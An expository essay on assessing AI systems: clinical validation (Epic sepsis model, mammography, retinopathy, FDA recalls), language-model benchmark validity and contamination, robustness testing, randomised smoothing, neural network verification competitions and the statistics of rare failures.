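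Many developers estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw new test sets at random from the one they have, allowing repeats, score the system on each, and measure how much the scores vary. This works for many metrics whose uncertainty has no simple formula. But it cannot show how the system would perform on kinds of patients missing from the original test set, because every new set contains only cases from that one.

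### Where to set the pass mark

Comparing the system with people who already do the job seems the natural way to set a pass mark. For a dermatology system, assessors then have to decide whether to compare it with the average dermatologist or the best one, and whether it must match that person on every measure. The answer depends partly on what the system is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software replacing a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner could be acceptable at a lower level of performance. If a system performs a new kind of procedure, there may be nobody to compare it with, and assessors have to judge directly how much harm is tolerable.

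A large British study shows how such a judgement enters a technical design. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) ran Google's mammography software on 115,973 stored mammograms from five screening services. The study tested for "noninferiority" with a 5% margin, so the software could do slightly worse than the first human reader and still pass. Its sensitivity was higher than the reader's (54.1% against 43.7%), and its specificity was a little lower (94.3% against 95.2%). The lower specificity means about nine more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, and the margin would have allowed about 50. Many women might accept nine more in exchange for the additional cancers found, but a researcher's choice of margin does not show that they would.

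Assessors also have to decide how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the pass mark is 94% and a system gets 95% of 500 cases right. It passes if the assessor looks only at the score, but fails if the assessor requires the lower end of the confidence interval, 93%, to reach the pass mark. With the same score on 2,500 cases, the lower end would be just above 94% and the system would pass under either rule. Using the lower end therefore rewards makers for testing on more cases. If only the score counts, the maker of a mediocre system has some reason to prefer a small test, where a lucky result is more likely.

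### Does measured accuracy hold up in use?

The best-known failure is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

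Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the tool on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The tool raised alerts during 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded alerts that came after a clinician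 had acted. Epic's arithmetic was correct, so an assessor who had checked it against Epic's own definition would probably have approved it.

Outside studies have since tested several of Epic's tools. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the results of 22 of them:

| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC from outside studies |
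|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool held up on average, though its results ranged from 0.63 in a group of COVID-19 patients to 0.85 in one hospital's surgical patients. Some of the gaps are also due to which patients were studied. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool included only cancer patients, who are harder to tell apart because so many are seriously ill. The third covered adults aged 65 and over, not just those with cancer, and found 0.82, which is closer to Epic's figure but still below it.

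Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022, and this time an outside check supported the company's reported figure. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems after the new model went live. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it performed better than the old model at every site.

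To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed an alarm threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The site with the best AUROC, 0.92, had a lower predictive value (20%) than a site with an AUROC of 0.85 (26%), mainly because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. The 95% interval at each site was only about one point either way, but the sites differed by up to ten points, so a narrow interval at one hospital is a poor guide to performance at another.

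These figures also leave out some patients. The model's scores are unreliable during the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. If those cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there instead of 60%. Wong and colleagues also note that each site had tuned the model on its own past patients, so the results may not apply to hospitals that skip this step. They add that the definition of sepsis required a clinician to have ordered tests and antibiotics, which an alert might itself prompt, so the study may overstate the model's accuracy.

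Researchers planned a trial run of Google's mammography software between its retrospective test on stored mammograms and its clinical use. They ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 British sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. They found a distribution shift and had to reset the alarm threshold. An assessment that used only the stored mammograms would have missed the shift.

Other systems have remained accurate in routine use. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, examined another Google system after it had screened more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. In a random sample of 4,537 patients, its sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so it did not pass any of these patients as healthy. Google employees were among the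 researchers, but random sampling from routine use is a strong design, and few makers have published a similar study. Studies of other retinopathy systems have also found high accuracy. *From validation to public health impact* cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%. Those figures cover only images clear enough to grade, and the results varied with the camera and the country's income level.

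The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises later results, in which sensitivity was significantly higher with AI support and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI-supported group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though this difference could be due to chance. The trial measured how well radiologists performed with the software, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know than the software's score alone.

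*From validation to public health impact* suggests that retinopathy suits automated reading because the images are structured, the disease has standard thresholds, and the decision to refer is clear. Sepsis, by contrast, has a disputed definition, and the records a model uses depend on what doctors have already done. I expect accuracy figures to apply more reliably at new sites for tasks like retinopathy screening, but even then the camera and the alarm threshold need checking at each site.

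### Recalls and missing studies

If premarket evidence matters, devices without it should have more problems after clearance. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recall records for 950 AI devices that the agency had cleared. Sixty devices (6.3%) were involved in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these, and 43% of all the events came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

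The same study found an even stronger association between recalls and ownership. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly. Alternatively, their products may be more widely used, so more people can notice a fault. A recall requires someone to detect a problem and act on it, so an inaccurate device that nobody checks will not be recalled.

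*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link between clinical testing and recalls in a largely overlapping set of 903 devices. Makers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. However, products that combined software with hardware had a far higher recall rate than software alone, and much of the difference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for this and other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without, and the intervals around these estimates overlapped heavily. Together, the two studies make it plausible that clinical testing prevents some recalls, but they do not establish how many.

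Evidence about patients' health is much scarcer than evidence about accuracy. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and three of those trials had a patient outcome, such as death or serious illness, as their main measure. The search relied on trial links in the FDA's summaries, so it probably missed some trials, but the conclusion would change only if it missed a great many.

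### Does a language-model test measure what its name promises?

American law limits how many kilowatt-hours a refrigerator of a given size may use in a year. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, give this as an example of the measurement rules found in mature industries. The kilowatt-hour is a standard unit, but there is no agreed unit for the "reasoning", "knowledge" and "bias" scores that developers of language models report.

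*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that social scientists call such abstract qualities *constructs* because they can't be measured directly the way height can. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the quality it is supposed to measure. A benchmark of school mathematics problems, for example, may also test reading comprehension, so a model might fail it by misreading the questions.

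Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. The results suggest that many benchmark designers give validity little attention:

- 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.
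- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Some flaws are easy to miss. The AIME mathematics exam, a popular source of questions, does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A score on it is therefore weak evidence of how well a system solves problems with harder arithmetic. The review is also limited, because its experts agreed with each other only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and it covers only articles from 2024 or earlier and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

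Researchers can also use the scores themselves to look for invalid tests. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order (convergent validity). They should agree less with benchmarks of something else, such as reasoning (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on the 48 that gave usable results.

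Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety quality often ranked models differently. Correlations among tests of bias, and among tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, were frequently close to zero or negative. Reasoning tests, by contrast, correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with each other, so a developer who reports high scores on both may be reporting the same thing twice. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model, predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked models about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

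A question in the bias test BBQ says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that one cannot tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype or reasoning badly. Desai and colleagues found that the average correlation of BBQ's accuracy score with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so an apparent reduction in bias could be an improvement in reasoning.

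Weak agreement does not prove that the safety tests are bad, because "bias" covers many behaviours, and a model could treat job applicants fairly while telling stereotyped stories. Desai and colleagues make this point. They did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on many tests at once. Their results cast more doubt on the labels than on the tests. An assessor who reads that a model "passed a bias benchmark" needs to know which behaviour the benchmark measured, because another test with the same label might have ranked the model quite differently.

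### Questions the model has already seen

Language models are trained on very large collections of text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmarks are also available. Contamination occurs when test questions, or close variants of them, end up in the training data. The model may then repeat a memorized answer to a question that was meant to test whether it could work the answer out.

Suppose a model can solve 70% of a certain kind of problem and has memorised the answers to 300 of the 1,000 questions in a benchmark. It will get those 300 right and about 490 of the other 700, for a score of 79%. The usual margin of error is 2.5 points, so the reported interval would be 76.5% to 81.5%, which excludes the true figure of 70%. Adding more questions from the same source would narrow the interval without bringing the score closer to 70%.

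Bean and colleagues point out that contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. It can also happen without copying, because researchers who spend years trying to improve on one benchmark end up favouring techniques that suit it. Bean and colleagues' worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid for its stated purpose, but models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind written by other researchers, probably because of contamination.

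They recommend checking for contamination when a benchmark is created and keeping some questions private, though outsiders cannot check the quality of private questions. Designers can also add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that makes copies of the benchmark easier to find in training data, or use a program to generate new questions.

An assessor who knows what a model is for can avoid part of the problem by writing new questions about that task. The 500 fixed questions for the financial advice chatbot in Paul and Nandy's study came close to this. The chatbot's fabrication rate rose by almost four points between two measurements, with margins of error of about 1.5 and 2.3 points, so the rise is too large to attribute to the choice of questions. The test showed the company that its product had become less accurate at the job it was sold to do, though it could not show whether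 the chatbot was good at "reasoning".

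## Can an assessment show that a system is robust?

A technical report on neural networks, which the EU has adopted as a standard, describes robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its performance under any circumstances. No system can do that. Even an excellent melanoma-detection app fails if a thumb covers the lens. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the word means little until somebody specifies what must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what").

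Two studies of medical image classifiers both reported on "robustness". In one, researchers attacked a classifier that looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides, using six kinds of deliberate manipulation, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a classifier to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using images from a hospital in Shenzhen, and tested it on American ones. Both classifiers were neural networks of the same general type, but a hospital that read one study would learn nothing about the risk examined in the other.

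### Writing a claim that someone can test

Suppose the maker of a melanoma app wants to show that it copes with photos taken in dim light or by an unsteady hand. A complete claim takes five steps (the figures here are invented):

1. System: version 3.1 of the classifier, including the software that crops and resizes each photo.
2. Behaviour: sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the app flags, at the alarm threshold that users will have.
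3. Disturbance: random noise, as in dim light, and blur, as from a moving hand.
4. Severity: noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, and blur with a standard deviation of two pixels.
5. Pass mark: sensitivity falls by no more than five percentage points, even at the upper end of the margin of error.

The maker would need a second claim about specificity, because an app that flagged every blurred photo would pass the first one easily.

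An assessor then runs the app on 1,000 photos of melanomas, testing each photo once as taken, once with added noise, and once with added blur.

| | As taken | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged | 900 | 880 | 800 |
| Flagged before the change, missed after it | – | 35 | 110 |
| Missed before the change, flagged after it | – | 15 | 10 |
| Fall in sensitivity, in points | – | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 10.0 ± 2.1 |

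If *b* photos go from flagged to missed, *c* go the other way, and there are *n* photos in all, the approximate 95% margin is:

**margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n**

Using the same photos each time makes the test more precise. With separate sets of 1,000 photos for the clean and noisy tests, the margin for noise would have been 2.7 points instead of 1.4.

An app that classifies moles from photos could pass a test for noise and fail one for blur, because noise adds fine detail while blur removes it. A classifier that relies on the ragged edge of a mole might still work on fairly noisy photos but fail when blur smooths the edge. Training on noisy photos could teach the classifier to rely only on coarse features, which might help with blur but make it less accurate on small moles. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* makes the general point that evidence about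 one type of change does not establish robustness to others. Separate tests of noise and blur also do not cover photos that have both, as many photos taken in the evening will.

The severity in step 4 matters as much as the pass mark. The app might have passed at half the blur, and a maker that chooses its own severity can usually find one that its app will pass. It would be better to base the severity on a sample of photos from real users. The assessor could measure how blurred they are and test at a level that, say, 95% of them do not exceed.

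### Testing on data from somewhere else

Assessors have complete control over artificial noise and blur, but testing with them covers only the changes that somebody thought to program. The alternative is to collect real data from a new place, as the tuberculosis researchers did.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe two compact networks that learned to recognise German traffic signs. Their developers also tested them on Belgian and Chinese signs:

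| Proportion correct | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 96.5% | 88.2% | 81.5% |
| Smaller network | 95.3% | 87.8% | 83.9% |

The developers had removed every type of sign that does not appear in the German collection, so unfamiliar types do not explain the fall. The larger network did better than the smaller one on the German signs but worse on the Chinese signs, so a buyer in China who chose by the German score would have picked the wrong network.

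However, this kind of test does not show what went wrong. The Chinese photos may differ in camera, lighting, cropping and sign design all at once, so an assessor cannot use the 81.5% to predict the score in Italy or to tell the maker what to fix. The two methods work best together, because an assessor can detect a problem with foreign data and then use controlled changes to help find its cause.

### Deliberately manipulated inputs

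A small change to an input can affect a classifier far more when an attacker chooses it than when it is random. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A toy classifier might multiply each number by either +1 or −1, add up the results, and decide by whether the total is above some threshold. If random noise moves every number up or down by 0.01, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 4. If an attacker chooses each direction so that every change pushes the total the same way, it moves by 1,505. The photo looks almost the same in both cases, but the attacker's change has 388 times the effect.

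Real networks are more complicated, but they have the same weakness. A tester with access to the network's internals can calculate how each pixel affects the error, change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeat while keeping the total change within a stated limit. Researchers often express the limit in brightness steps. A limit of 8/255 means no value may move by more than eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Testers without that access have to search by submitting inputs and observing the answers.

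The usual result is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly both unaltered and under every attack tried. This is an upper limit on the true share, because a more thorough search might have found attacks that work on more of the images. One problem set in the competition contains networks with failures that its designers deliberately made hard for the standard search to find. Fixed sets of attacks also overstate robustness against adversaries who adapt their attacks to the system.

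Not every system needs to be tested against deliberate attempts to trick it. Tamponi and colleagues consider this test crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily for an epidemiologist's forecasts of how a virus will spread. Users of a melanoma app have little reason to trick it, so its assessor should probably spend the time testing how it handles blurry images.

### A guarantee from random noise

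Mathematical methods try to rule out failures instead of searching for them. One of the best known is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. A program makes many copies of a photo, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and has the classifier label all of them. The most common label becomes the answer. If the classifier gives the winning label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change to the photo smaller than R can alter the answer:

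**R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))**

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. The size of a change to the photo is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values. The formula works because a small change to the photo shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, which limits how many votes can switch.

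If σ = 0.25 and a melanoma classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "melanoma" and 10% "harmless", then R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. An attacker could change a single value by 0.32, or about 82 brightness steps, without altering the answer. But if the attacker spread the change evenly over all 150,528 values, the guarantee would cover only about a fifth of a brightness step per value.

The noise in the maker's claim has a standard deviation of 0.05, which adds up to a total change of about 19, or 60 times R. The app may well cope with this noise, since random noise is much less harmful than an attack of the same size, but the guarantee does not cover it. The guarantee also does not cover ordinary blur, a change of lighting or a slight rotation, all of which can alter many pixels at once. It concerns only whether the answer stays the same, so if the classifier mistakes a melanoma for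 a harmless mole, smoothing can certify that wrong answer.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. If all 1,000 copies in a sample get the same label, p_A is at least 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.62. With 100,000 unanimous copies, R rises to 0.95, so a hundred times as much computing increases the radius by about half. Adding more noise can reduce R, because σ multiplies the radius but the noise also hides the mole. If doubling σ to 0.5 reduced p_A from 90% to 70%, R would fall from 0.32 to 0.26.

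### Proving it for every input

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set, instead of testing a sample. A typical property is that a classifier gives the correct label to every image within a certain distance of a given one. The verifier searches for a counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

Most verifiers calculate limits on what each layer of the network can produce, but these limits can be wider than the true range. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂, so each result lies between −2 and 2. The next layer adds the two results. The simplest method treats them as independent and concludes that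 their sum lies between −4 and 4. But x₂ cancels out, so the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. If the property requires the sum to stay below 3, the simple method returns "unknown" even though the property is true. Errors like this grow from layer to layer.

Better methods track how the neurons depend on each other. A "complete" verifier also splits the region into smaller parts until it can settle each one, so it always reaches an answer given unlimited time. But the problem is NP-complete for the most common type of network, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially. Memory is another limit, because the weights of one very wide layer can take up about 4 gigabytes before the verifier starts calculating. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks by dividing the weights between two processors, without changing the results.

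### How far proofs had scaled by late 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives verifiers a network, a property to check and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main problem sets in 2025. By 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 main problem sets. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

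The 94% is weak evidence about commercial systems, because participants propose the problems and often adjust them to suit the tools. Almost a third of the problems concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (the numbers that a network learns). The largest network has 138 million parameters, but it is used in only 18 problems, some of which allow changes to just one pixel. One problem set is devoted to vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Its two networks have at most 76,000 parameters and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their proposers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. Two other sets include larger networks with transformer parts, but those networks have only four or five inputs.

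The regions can also be tiny. One set of problems tests whether a robot's vision system recognises an object when its camera moves. A buyer would want to know this, but the movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Verification is more useful when a network is small and its inputs have a physical meaning. The competition's oldest example is a set of networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, so a proof can cover a whole range of encounters rather than small changes to one photo. *Veriphi* (2026) applied a verifier to a larger network, with 105.8 million parameters, that plans cargo for Airbus transport aircraft. The verifier succeeded on 4 of 10 sampled problems when the problem data could vary by 5%. Ten problems are too few to estimate a success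 rate, but each took only 2.6 seconds on average.

Researchers have barely begun to prove that language models are robust. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to prove that GPT-2, a small, long outdated model with 124 million parameters, would predict the same next word fragment after a very slight change to its input. It succeeded for 54% of 50 samples, and for 40% after the researchers widened a safety margin to remove unsound proofs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most defences for language models have no provable guarantee, but expects proofs of individual properties to become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

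Some researchers have settled for weaker guarantees. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful response, and *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies performance on accidentally altered prompts up to a permitted failure rate, such as 10%. The second method worked to a limited extent on some tasks. A certificate that permits a 10% failure rate could still be useful to an assessor, provided that the buyer knows the rate.

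### Can the verifiers be trusted?

A verifier is a program and may have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner returned one such result and the runner-up none. Two researchers had an AI coding assistant write the runner-up over two months. The organisers include some problems with known answers to catch such errors, and in the long term they want tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

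Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers model a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but computers round at every step. An input very close to the boundary between two labels may therefore get different labels on different machines. Some tools verify the actual software, including its rounding, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that their upper limit is networks of 64 to 512 neurons.

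Proofs and tests can also give different results without either being wrong. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examined classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. Some did well in tests but had regions of provable failure in their internal representation of text. The researchers rightly conclude that testing cannot replace verification, but they proved the failures without constructing a prompt that triggers one, so how often a user could reach those regions is unknown. The small text classifiers in the competition have the reverse problem. Their proofs cover a mathematical box drawn around known paraphrases of a sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it.

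### What robustness costs

Making a network easier to certify usually makes it less accurate. One set of problems in the competition uses networks that developers trained specifically for provable robustness. Their task is CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories on which ordinary networks have long exceeded 95%. "Certified" is the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no permitted change alters the label:

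| Network and permitted change | Correct on ordinary pictures | Certified | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training the standard network to withstand changes four times as large lowered its ordinary accuracy by 26 points. That would be a very bad trade-off for a melanoma app, because every user would get less accurate results and hardly anyone would attempt an attack. A smaller loss might be worth accepting for a face recognition system at a border, where some people have strong reasons to attack it.

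The table also shows how a shortage of computing power can distort a comparison. At 2/255, the results don't establish whether the wide network or the standard one is more robust. The verifier certified 60.3% of pictures for the wide network and 66.0% for the standard one, but it ran out of time on 14.3% of the wide network's pictures, and unsettled pictures count as uncertified. If all the unsettled pictures for both networks turned out to be safe, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. Across these four networks and two others, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems after 1,000 seconds each, or about 830 hours of computing without an answer.

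Tamponi and colleagues mention batch normalisation, a common training technique that raises accuracy but makes some networks more vulnerable to attack. An assessor who measures only accuracy or only robustness before and after such a change will miss the effect on the other.

### Forty-four requirements for an audit

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* is the most thorough attempt so far to set out what a robustness audit should include. Its researchers screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and the practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on components from outside suppliers. Six requirements bear most directly on whether a result means what it appears to mean:

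- The audit states its claim, its assumptions and the reasons for any exclusions.
- The test data cover the people, rare cases and operating conditions in the claim, with enough examples of each.
- Auditors choose tests that match the problem, and use several methods where one is not enough.
- They compare accuracy, fairness, cost and other properties before and after any measure to improve robustness.
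- If money or computing time limits the testing, the conclusion covers only what the auditors assessed.
- Disturbances, measures and pass marks suit the field in which people will use the system.

Between 80% and 86% of the practitioners agreed with each of these. This agreement is encouraging but not very informative, because few people would deny that test data should be sufficient. The respondents were also fairly inexperienced: 40% had worked on robustness assessment for less than a year, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. The literature search accepted only records that mentioned both practitioners (or a similar group) and interviews or surveys, which probably excluded much of the technical research on attacks and proofs. Most importantly, the researchers have not yet tested whether audits that follow the requirements work. A trial could give two groups of auditors the same systems with known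 weaknesses, let only one group use the requirements, and count the weaknesses each group finds.

### One standard for everything, or one for each field?

Somebody still has to choose the disturbances, severities and pass marks, and EU documents differ on how far standards should set them. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a few general requirements for all AI systems, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. It also expects the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses. The Commission goes further in its formal request to the standards bodies, allowing for specifications for particular fields where relevant and asking for at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from.

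General standards are easier to write and maintain, and they apply to products that no sector committee has considered. Practitioners in the requirements survey also warned against overburdening low-risk systems and against imposing identical tools everywhere. The objection to general standards is that they leave the provider to make every choice that affects the result. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that anyone can write requirements that are both generic and specific enough, and the draft standards have not yet shown that it can be done.

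*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) offers some support for the objection. Five researchers reviewed three general AI frameworks (one American, one British and one European) line by line and identified 136 security concerns. Poorly defined processes in the frameworks were among the main causes. The evidence is indirect because, as the researchers acknowledge, the frameworks are not security standards. The count also depends on what the researchers regarded as a concern.

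Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered compromise. General standards would define the terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the relevant disturbances and explain how to test for them. A shared online collection of recommended methods would be kept up to date between revisions of the standards, and providers could suggest additions. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* similarly proposes that standards set what a claim must contain and what evidence it needs, but leave methods and thresholds adaptable as long as providers justify them.

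The layered approach seems right, but "field" has to be defined narrowly. The kidney cancer and tuberculosis classifiers both belong to medical imaging, yet they needed entirely different tests. A standard for all medical imaging would therefore leave the choice of tests open again, while one for reading chest X-rays across hospitals could specify which scanners to include and how large a fall in sensitivity to tolerate. The shared collection would also need an independent editor, because providers have an interest in suggesting tests that their own products pass.

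## How much does a clean test record rule out?

Suppose someone writes that narrow standard for chest X-rays, and a product passes every test in it. The product may still fail in use, because a system that rarely fails will often pass a limited number of trials by luck. How high its failure rate could be depends on how many trials it passed.

If a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, it survives one trial with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

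**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The true rate may be far below the limit, but nobody can tell that from the record alone. For a system with ten million uses a day, the limits work out as follows:

| Clean trials | Upper limit on failure rate | Possible failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295,000 |
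| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

To rule out more than one failure a day, testers would need as many clean trials as the system handles in three days of real use. A single failure in 1,000 trials would raise the limit only from 0.30% to 0.47%, so a clean record is not much stronger evidence than an almost clean one. (The interval around DAIRET's perfect score on 25 patients comes from the same formula, with 2.5% in place of 5%.)

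### Rates too low to test

A limit of 0.3% might be good enough for a program that sorts photos, but critical systems on airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That estimate covers a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

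Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 units at once would reduce the average to 114 years, but one failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

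Engineers can try to save time by fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli applied this method to published data on a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, which leaves engineers with faults that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

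Systems that act rarely and are quick to test are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli give an expected test time of 1.3 years. However, somebody also has to decide whether each output is correct, which can take much longer than running the test, especially when the output is a page of advice rather than a number.

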